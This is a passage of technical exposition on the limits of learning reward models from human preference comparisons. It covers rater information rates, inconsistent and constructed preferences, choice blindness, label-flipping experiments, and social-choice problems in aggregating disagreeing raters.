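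To measure the effect of rater error, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with a simulated rater who always chose the clip with the higher true reward. In the games, training on 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 3,300 perfect ones, which is 40% fewer. That would correspond to a rater who is right about 92% of the time and supplies 0.6 bits per comparison. This conversion is rough, since they suggest that disagreement between contractors and uneven timing of the labels may also have contributed. Still, the loss is much smaller than the 0.2-bit estimate for chatbot replies implies, perhaps because it is easier to see which of two cars is ahead than which of two answers is more helpful.

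The reward model scores far more outputs than people label. Christiano and colleagues taught a car in the racing game Enduro to keep level with the traffic using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or about 3,000 frames per comparison. Ziegler and colleagues' text-style experiments used up to 400 scored samples per comparison.

Scoring more outputs doesn't teach a reward model anything more about the raters. If 5,000 comparisons carry 0.2 bits each, the model gets about 1,000 bits from people, however many samples it later scores. If it then picks the best of 16 replies to each of a million prompts, it makes up to four million bits' worth of choices, and the rest of the information it needs has to come from elsewhere. A reward model built from a language model, unlike the early neural networks for music, can already represent much about grammar, relevance and tone before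 it sees its first comparison, so the labels only have to determine which of these features raters care about and how much.

The few labels are therefore very useful if the reward model generalises as people would, but they lead to widespread errors if it doesn't.

### Choosing what to ask

Since labels are scarce, it makes sense to ask raters about the most informative pairs. Finding an item's place in a ranking of 1,000 may take hundreds of comparisons if the other items are chosen in random order. It takes about ten if each comparison is with the middle item of the remaining range, because each answer then provides about one bit of information. If a reward model can already predict a rater's choice with 95% confidence, her answer provides at most 0.29 bits, even if she never makes a mistake.

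Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of their comparisons, and asked raters about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. A single model may give each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred because it has too little data to compare them, or because it has learned that they are equally good. Differences between the models' predictions are a sign of too little data, which another label helps to fix.

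Choosing pairs by how much the models disagree did not reliably work. When Christiano and colleagues tested it with simulated raters, it led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. They call the method a crude approximation and say it would be better to estimate how valuable each answer is likely to be. Disagreement could mislead in several ways. The models may disagree about strange behaviour that the policy will soon stop producing, so the answer comes too late to matter. They may also all be wrong in the same way, in which case they won't disagree. And with real raters, the pairs on which the models disagree may be hard for people to judge too, so each answer contains more error.

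When to ask raters for comparisons also matters. Christiano and colleagues asked most often at the start of training, and roughly halved the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. They kept asking throughout because a policy in training starts to produce behaviour that the first comparisons did not cover.

A comparison can supply at most one bit of information, however the questions are chosen. If raters supply 0.2 bits on an average pair, better questions could give at most a fivefold improvement, and only if raters answered them all without error.

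### When one output is hours of work

Human judgement was cheap in the 2017 experiments because the clips were short. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for a game cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

Christiano and colleagues also measured how the time per judgement depends on clip length. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time grew roughly in proportion to the clip, and the researchers used the shortest clips for which this held. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times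 as many judgements in less than ten times as much human time.

AI agents can now work for hours on a single task, such as adding a feature to a large program. If properly reviewing one piece of work takes an hour, comparing two takes two hours, so a rater can make 20 comparisons in a 40-hour week. At 0.2 bits per comparison, her week's work provides 4 bits, the same as one error-free pick from 16 pictures. Careful reviewers may well be more accurate, but even error-free comparisons would provide only one bit each, or 20 bits a week.

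A rater's preference also applies to the whole of the work, so if an agent has taken thousands of steps, the preference doesn't show which of them made the difference. Raters could judge short excerpts more quickly, but an excerpt may be impossible to judge by itself. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is what went wrong in Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. In software, a change that looks sensible in the second hour of work may cause a failure in the seventh, and a rater who sees only the second hour will approve of it.

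In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, with or without AI tools. With the tools, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and accepted less than 44% of it. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The trial used the tools of early 2025 and measured speed rather than the quality of the output. But these developers knew their projects well and had worked on the tasks themselves, and their overall impression of whether the tools had helped was still wrong. A rater who compares two long pieces of work after a quick look has less to go on.

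When a rater spends two hours reading, it is wasteful to collect only her choice between A and B. In a few more minutes, she could mark the step where the work went wrong or write a paragraph about what she would change. Her notes would be harder to turn into a reward than the choice, but they would record much more of what she found out.

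## Choices that do not reflect a stable preference

Even a rested rater with plenty of time may have no settled preference between two outputs. If she has to pick one anyway, her choice looks the same in the data as a considered judgement. Training on it assumes that she had a preference, that her answer reflected it, and that she would answer the same way next week.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that these assumptions often fail, especially when raters judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They accept that many comparisons are sound when one reply is clearly better than the other. But they object that researchers have put great effort into combining raters' answers and very little into checking whether those answers are preferences at all.

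### Answers without a settled preference

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no real opinion. The term goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave barely related answers. People without an opinion answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant, and the results shift a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

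A constructed preference, which the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995, is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Raters may also read a criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting.

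Suppose a user writes that her dog has died and asks whether to get another. Reply A lists things to consider, and reply B is mostly sympathy. A rater who prefers A but clicks on B by mistake has made a random error and would probably correct it if asked again. A rater who doesn't care which reply wins has a non-attitude, so asking again just produces another random choice. A third rater might choose B just after reading a sad conversation and A after a run of factual questions. Her preference is constructed, and she means both answers. A rater who reads "helpful" as informative will choose A every time, while a colleague who reads it as comforting will always choose B. Both are consistent, but they are answering different questions. If they agreed on what "helpful" meant and still chose differently, they would have a real disagreement, which needs a different remedy.

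These cases affect training differently. Random choices do fairly little harm, because over many comparisons they produce a score gap of about zero, which is correct for two outputs between which raters have no preference. Raters without a preference do more harm when they choose by some cue, such as length. Constructed preferences average out to something meaningful if raters see the outputs in varied wordings and contexts, but if everyone sees the same wording, the reward model also learns the effect of that wording. When readings differ, the score is a blend that depends on how many raters held each one. Clearer instructions would help more with this than extra raters.

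### Asking the same people again

The simplest way to test whether a preference is stable is to ask for it twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%.

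Agreeing with themselves 68% of the time is not much better than a coin toss, even though these people were judging answers to their own questions. If each person has a usual answer to every pair and is equally likely to depart from it each time, 68% agreement means they depart from it one time in five, by the same calculation as for agreement between two raters. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed with one another about 63% of the time, on a different set of replies. If people agree with themselves only slightly more often than with others, much of the apparent disagreement between raters is inconsistency within each rater.

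Participants who had called one reply "much better" chose it again in 74% of 46 comparisons, while those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 59% of 29. It is plausible that stronger preferences are more stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on a moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as their number of dependants and the years of life they stood to gain. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the sides and the order of the facts so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

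On average, participants departed from their most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. A rate of 20% is substantial, since someone who guessed every time would depart from their most common answer only about 35% of the time. It also matches the one in five from the chatbot study.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable preferences than for those with the most stable. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, but their choices alone don't show why. They may have been saving effort, in which case a developer would want their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better.

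People's answers also change with the form of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge the same 720 pairs of chatbot replies both by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two. The preference implied by a student's scores matched her direct choice only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, but in 12% of cases the student scored one reply higher and chose the other. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student may have interpreted it differently when scoring than when comparing. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since the students did the two tasks at different times.

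Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that students agreed with one another about as well when scoring as when comparing. This goes against the usual reason for collecting comparisons, that people's scores are less consistent.

### Scores that change with the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various requests. The more widely used preference datasets were unsuitable because the same rater rarely judges the same output twice.

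When the same person scored two similar prompts, the scores were inconsistent for 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

The PRISM rate is hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same reply, and giving different replies different scores is not inconsistent. An appendix also reports a rate of 55% from a much larger pool of pairs. Both datasets also consist of scores, which can drift without changing how any two replies compare.

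For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Another four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 91 for a reply that just repeated the prompt, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

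We can't conclude much from these proportions. The researchers classified the cases by judgement, partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is no surprise that they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The person who gave "Hello" three different scores may have been careless or used the scale differently each time. And since the 44 pairs all came from a search for large differences, we can't use them to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

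The evidence on wording is better. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of PluriHarms requests that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. For a pair asking how to find weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave the two versions very different scores, but the average scores were 48 and 49, so the individual differences cancelled out. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% of people gave very different scores, and the averages were 80 and 65. More raters would not close that gap, because the wording moved people in the same direction. However, the two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, and only one researcher decided that they were.

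Their best-known finding is that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

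But a person who scores every request about violence near 100 counts as consistent by this measure, while one who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones counts as less consistent. The lenient raters may have been making finer distinctions. It is also unclear how the 18.6% relates to the counts in the appendix, where 17 verdicts flip when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. The result shows that the choice of which raters to drop can change a safety label, but not that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

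### Secretly swapped choices

In 2005, psychologists asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People objected to only 13% of the swaps, and often explained a choice they hadn't made. The psychologists called this effect "choice blindness".

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would object when their preference choices were swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen reply alone and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply and presented it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged.

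In one example, a participant chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. In Wu's analysis, which used AI raters with manual checks, only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped-in reply. Another 35% fitted the reply the person had chosen, and 36% were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it".

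People who don't object when their choice is swapped may still have noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured the pupils of 64 people, since pupils widen with surprise, as they chose between photographs or between faces. The computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when the person said nothing. Afterwards, participants picked out 135 (66%) of the 206 swaps they hadn't mentioned. Many said they had thought that they pressed the wrong key, that the computer had made an error, or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

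People later identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned when the items were photographs, but only 29% when they were faces, and with faces they also picked out some pairs that nobody had swapped. This result may not carry over to text, because participants in the laboratory openly objected to more than half of the swaps, compared with 9% in Wu's online study, and two unfamiliar paragraphs may be harder to remember than two pictures. Still, participants in Wu's study may have noticed some of the 91% of swaps they did not object to, so "undetected" is too strong a word for that group.

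Wu replies that this makes no difference to training. A company records labels, not pupil sizes, so a wrong label that a rater notices but doesn't report does as much damage as one that goes unnoticed. That is true if something has reversed the label. But the participants chose before the swap, and an ordinary annotation program would have saved those choices, so the 91% does not estimate how many labels are wrong. It suggests that asking raters to review their answers would catch few errors made elsewhere, for instance by faulty software. Wu cites one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The bug was found only months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

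The participants' original choices may be more worrying than the swaps, because they matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. This suggests that many people had little preference to begin with.

### How reward models respond to wrong labels

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. He reversed a random share of the labels in a training set of 160,800 comparisons, then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. He measured each model's reward margin, the average score of the preferred outputs minus that of the rejected ones, on comparisons he had not altered. The smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at 33%.

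Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, hardly moved. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5. The reason is that accuracy counts only which output gets the higher score. If raters choose A with probability p, and a share s of the labels is then reversed at random, the recorded share for A is

(1 − s)p + s(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

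As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the probability that a label favors A stays above one half. The score gap shrinks, as it does when tired raters answer at random, but A still scores higher.

The damage comes from changes in the ranking, not from smaller margins in themselves. Halving every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β, which a developer can offset by halving β, and best-of-N would still pick the same outputs. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's ranking changed on 11% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

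Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. Picking improved quality less as more labels were wrong, although each model gave its own picks increasingly high scores. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, not human ratings.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, whereas reversing those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. If this result holds up, it is a problem for learning from human preferences, because people's choices are least stable on close pairs.

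Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Each comparison adjusts the model in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. This factor is 0.5 for a tie but only 0.12 for a correctly labelled pair with a gap of 2, so close pairs dominate when the labels are right. If the labels are reversed, the factor is still 0.5 for the tie but rises to 0.88 for the clear pair, and the adjustment is in the wrong direction. By this reasoning, reversing the clear pairs should do more harm. The explanation is incomplete at best, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on its result.

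### Whether averaging or better models would help

Inconsistencies can average out, as they largely did for the app question. They did not for the reactor requests, where the wording seems to have shifted most people's choices in the same direction.

A developer could model the noise by estimating each rater's reliability and giving less weight to unreliable raters, but a single score per rater would miss most of the variation in inconsistency seen in the PluriHarms scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in those scores varied more than four times as much between themes as between people, and that age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of it. A model could also include the difficulty of each item, but estimating difficulty would require repeated judgements. With only one answer per pair, no model can tell an indifferent rater from a rater with a mild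 preference.

Carelessness explains some cases, like the high score for a reply that repeated the prompt. It is a poor explanation for the inconsistency in the kidney study, which excluded everyone who failed an attention check. The remaining participants were less consistent on harder comparisons, and those who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent. Attention checks detect only severe inattention, so they can't rule out brief lapses, but lapses alone would not produce this pattern.

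The remaining objection to repeating items is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to make finer distinctions. If a rater's true consistency is 68%, the standard error after 20 repeats is about 10 points. A hundred repeats would bring it below 5 points, but a rater who does only a few hundred comparisons would then spend much of her time on repeats.

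Repeating a comparison also can't reveal that raters interpret a criterion differently, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give the same answer each time. To find these differences, a developer has to ask raters how they understand the criterion, or look for types of output on which groups of raters consistently disagree with each other.

Filtering out inconsistent judgements or raters also has drawbacks. Because slight preferences had low consistency, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the strong ones, which left 291 of its 821 judgements. Dropping the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms would have removed many of the more lenient ones. A less drastic option is to let raters say that they have no preference, as the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study did for a fifth of their comparisons. That would keep some arbitrary choices out of the data, provided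 raters don't use the option to avoid hard comparisons.

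## Averaging over people who disagree

Raters can want different things even if each has a stable preference and reports it correctly, but the reward model gives each output a single score. Fitting the model combines the raters' choices much as an election combines votes, under a voting rule the developer may never have considered.

### How a majority's first choice can lose

Suppose 55% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 45% rank B over C over A. They compare all three pairs equally often. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 45% of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, so it wins 72.5% overall. C wins 22.5% overall.

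Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these choices puts B 0.53 above A, and A 0.99 above C. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% do. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives B about 200 times as often as A, although most raters like A best.

This happens because the best fit makes each output's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. For B, the predicted rates of 63% and 82% have the same average as the actual rates of 45% and 100%. An output with a higher score also has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank outputs by how often they win overall. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count, which in a three-candidate election gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and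 colleagues, 2026) traces the equality between predicted and actual averages to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a more general result about hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity, the day of the week, the objective she was told to judge by, and how she interprets a criterion. With unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give each output any score, reward learning combines the choices made in different hidden contexts by Borda count. Real reward models only approximate this, because they see few comparisons and have to generalise.

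B is a reasonable winner because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of raters rank A last. The Borda count favours outputs that most people find acceptable, which critics say leads it to favour bland ones. Either A or B is a defensible winner, but a developer who thinks of reward learning as measurement may not realise that they are choosing between them.

### Majority cycles

In that example, A at least beats both rivals head to head, but sometimes no option beats all the others. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

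Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A also scores above C. Three standard voting rules pick different winners. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, picks B.

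Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not using scores. It trains the policy to do as well as possible in comparisons against any other policy, and the solution may be a mixture of outputs. For the 23 voters, the mixture is 27% A, 64% B and 9% C, and no other mixture beats it on average. When one option beats all others, however, the solution is to always give that option, so everyone in the 55/45 example would get A.

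### A minority with much to lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs each of the 80% who are high-income 1 unit of benefit, and gives each of the others 20 units. The average effect is

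0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2.

But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving out the grant, so the score gap is log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1, the policy is about a million times as likely to leave the grant out as to mention it.

If the information were worth only 2 units to low-income students, the average effect would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right by the same standard, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always rank outputs by average benefit.

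Raters' inconsistency might reveal some of the missing information about how strongly they feel, since people contradict themselves less when they care more. But the logistic curve used to model their choices flattens, so a strong preference and an overwhelming one both produce nearly certain choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives worst-case bounds for a model in which benefits range from 0 to 1 and the chance that a rater chooses one output over another is the logistic function of η times the difference in benefit. When η is large, the best output can provide at least about η times the average benefit of the Borda winner. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a ratio lower than about η/2, which Nash learning achieves. These worst cases may be far from typical.

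Giving more weight to stronger preferences is not always good either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters who can state how strongly they feel can also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects the two other raters to give it 6 each. By giving it 0 instead of 3, she lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median would be 6 whatever score she gave.

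Comparisons also give people a reason to lie about their preferences. In the 55/45 example, A's supporters could falsely rank C above B, which would lower B's average win rate to 45% and give A the top score.

### Who is asked and what they see

The choice of outputs to compare can decide the winner without any change in preferences. If raters in the 55/45 example had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.20 higher. C reverses the result, although nobody likes it best. Suppose the developer draws both outputs in each pair at random from the policy's replies, and C makes up a share c of those replies. Counting a pair of identical replies as half a win for each, B's average win rate minus A's is

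0.5c − 0.05,

so B gets the top score if C makes up more than 10% of the replies, and A gets it if C makes up less.

Paraphrases can therefore change the outcome. With one version of each reply, C makes up a third of the sample, and B wins. With ten wordings of A and one each of B and C, C makes up only a twelfth, and A wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, so that ten paraphrases count for little more than one reply. But the developer must then choose how to measure similarity, and that choice affects the scores instead.

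The choice of raters matters at least as much. If a developer drew 40 raters, about as many as InstructGPT used, at random from a population that favored A over B by 55 to 45, B's supporters would outnumber A's roughly one time in five. Real rater pools are not random samples. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have mostly recruited through crowdwork platforms and contractors, and suggest borrowing methods that governments use to select representative citizens' assemblies.

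For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and American censuses. Participants wrote their own prompts, many on controversial subjects, and scored replies from up to four of 21 language models. The pool was much broader than usual, but it consisted entirely of English-speaking crowdworkers and still skewed white, Western and educated.

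The models' ranking depended on who judged them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since random samples of 100 people also disagreed substantially about which model was best, and the same person's scores in PRISM were often inconsistent. People in different places also ask about different things, but Kirk and colleagues found that people still disagreed when their prompts were nearly identical, such as when several asked whether God exists.

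They then simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the US sample less well than those picked by representative groups. Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the whole sample slightly better than representative groups did, but suited non-white participants less well. As in the Pell Grant example, a higher average hid a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it was one of the four on offer, compared with about 25% by chance. The models date from 2023, and people's preferences between whole models may not match their preferences between two replies from the same model.

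### Scores that keep the disagreement

One remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each output. In the simpler of Siththaranjan and colleagues' two versions, each output has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(rater chooses A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A polarising output sometimes beats excellent rivals and sometimes loses to poor ones, and the model accounts for this with a large σ.

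They tested the idea on Anthropic's dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The training data did not include which objective applied to each pair. When trained on both kinds of pair, the model attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context, compared with 11% when trained on the helpfulness pairs alone and 23% on the harmlessness pairs alone. A developer could use this figure to find out how much disagreement a dataset contains before deciding what to do about it.

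The researchers also tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of pair scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores from the better of the two distributional models reduced this to 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the bottom 1%, because the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, at 31% and 32%, when answers were judged by their average scores. The researchers tested only how the reward models scored answers and did not train a chatbot on them.

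Judging by the bottom 1% nearly gives a veto to whoever would dislike an answer most. A veto makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it could also suppress a blunt answer that most users want. The distribution doesn't solve the Pell Grant problem either, because the model still infers the distribution from comparisons.

### Separate models for groups and individuals

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group of raters. One comparison per person isn't enough to identify the groups, because an even split between a short reply and a long one could mean indifference or strong disagreement. If each rater judges two such pairs, only those with a settled taste will reliably choose the same length twice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.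 This method requires records of which comparisons came from the same person, which public datasets often lack.

Separate models still leave the developer to decide which one serves which user. For the 55/45 example, the options compare as follows.

| What the system gives | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always A (the majority's choice) | 55% | 45% |
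| Always B (the Borda winner) | 45% | 0% |
| A 55% of the time, B 45% | 50.5% | about 25% |
| Each group's favourite | 100% | 0% |

Mixing answers in proportion to their support preserves variety, but it gives many more people their last choice than always giving B does. Matching users to groups works best if the system knows which group each user belongs to. It also divides the labels among the groups, so a small group's model learns from few comparisons. People within a group may still disagree.

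Personalisation estimates a separate reward for each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers it from a reference set of the user's own comparisons. At the earlier rough estimate of 0.2 bits per comparison, 20 comparisons provide only about four bits, enough to identify which of 16 equally common types a user belongs to.

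Attempts to personalise reward models have had modest results so far. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) found that reward models that did well on general questions did less well on user-specific ones. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding a user's profile helped some methods, but in one setting it lowered a Bradley-Terry model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71% to 69%. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to judge personalised replies, and their scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. Trained raters agreed only moderately with one another on the same task, so the ratings may be a poor standard, and the user's own judgement would be a better one.

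Personalisation favours people who use a system often enough to teach it their tastes. It can also reinforce a user's existing views or flatter her. It doesn't help when an answer affects other people. If a user wants help harassing someone, for example, her preference isn't enough to decide whether the system should provide it. Conitzer and colleagues compare the general problem to a group choosing a restaurant. People who disagree can eat in different places, but that option isn't available when a government needs one system for all its citizens.

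### Choosing a voting rule deliberately

If a single standard has to serve everyone, the developer can at least choose how to combine people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury of raters rank the same outputs, combining their rankings with a stated voting rule, and training the reward model on the result.

Some developers already change the rule, without describing it that way, by asking several people about each pair and keeping only the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on those labels ranks outputs by how many others they beat head to head, which is the Copeland rule. In the 55/45 example, this data cleaning changes the winner from B to A.

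Suppose a voting rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such a rule can't meet all three of these conditions: it always follows a unanimous preference, it decides between two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't make one person a dictator. Anyone choosing a voting rule must therefore decide which conditions, or axioms, to give up.

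*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two axioms. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does.

The 55/45 example violates majority consistency. Bradley-Terry scores satisfy unanimity when every output has its own free score, but Ge and colleagues proved that they can violate it when the score is a weighted sum of an output's features. In their construction, one output has slightly less of feature 1 and slightly more of feature 2 than another. Everyone prefers the first output, the majority because they value feature 2 highly and the minority because they dislike feature 1. But larger differences among the other outputs determine the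 weights, and those weights make the loss on feature 1 count for more than the gain on feature 2, so the model ranks the second output higher.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this. It allows only rankings that the reward model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the output with the most head-to-head wins among those that come first in an allowed ranking, then fills the remaining places in order the same way. The rule satisfies both axioms and two others: an output that most raters rank first comes first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

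Applying the rule requires knowing which output the majority prefers in every pair, and which preferences are unanimous. Estimating this means asking many people about the same pairs, which usually yields less information per label than asking about new ones. The rule also favours majorities regardless of their size. It would choose A in the 55/45 example, and it counts a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

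Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods. More recently, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) described a trainable algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model, on both synthetic and real preference data. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show how to choose a voting rule by changing the reward model's loss function, though satisfying some axioms makes optimisation less stable. Whether a developer should want A or B remains an open question in all of this work.

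### When one standard is good enough

A developer might reasonably ignore the problems with averaging preferences for most requests. Models trained on averaged preferences already serve hundreds of millions of people, and the gains from personalisation may not justify its complexity, cost and risks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) presents this argument and replies that satisfied users don't know how much better a personalised system could serve them. That is true, but it doesn't show that the improvement would be large.

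Some evidence suggests that raters share a standard. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new raters almost as well as those of the raters they had learned from, although both groups came from the same kind of pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward learning ranks outputs by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved pattern for every output. This condition is plausible when raters judge whether a program runs or a translation is accurate.

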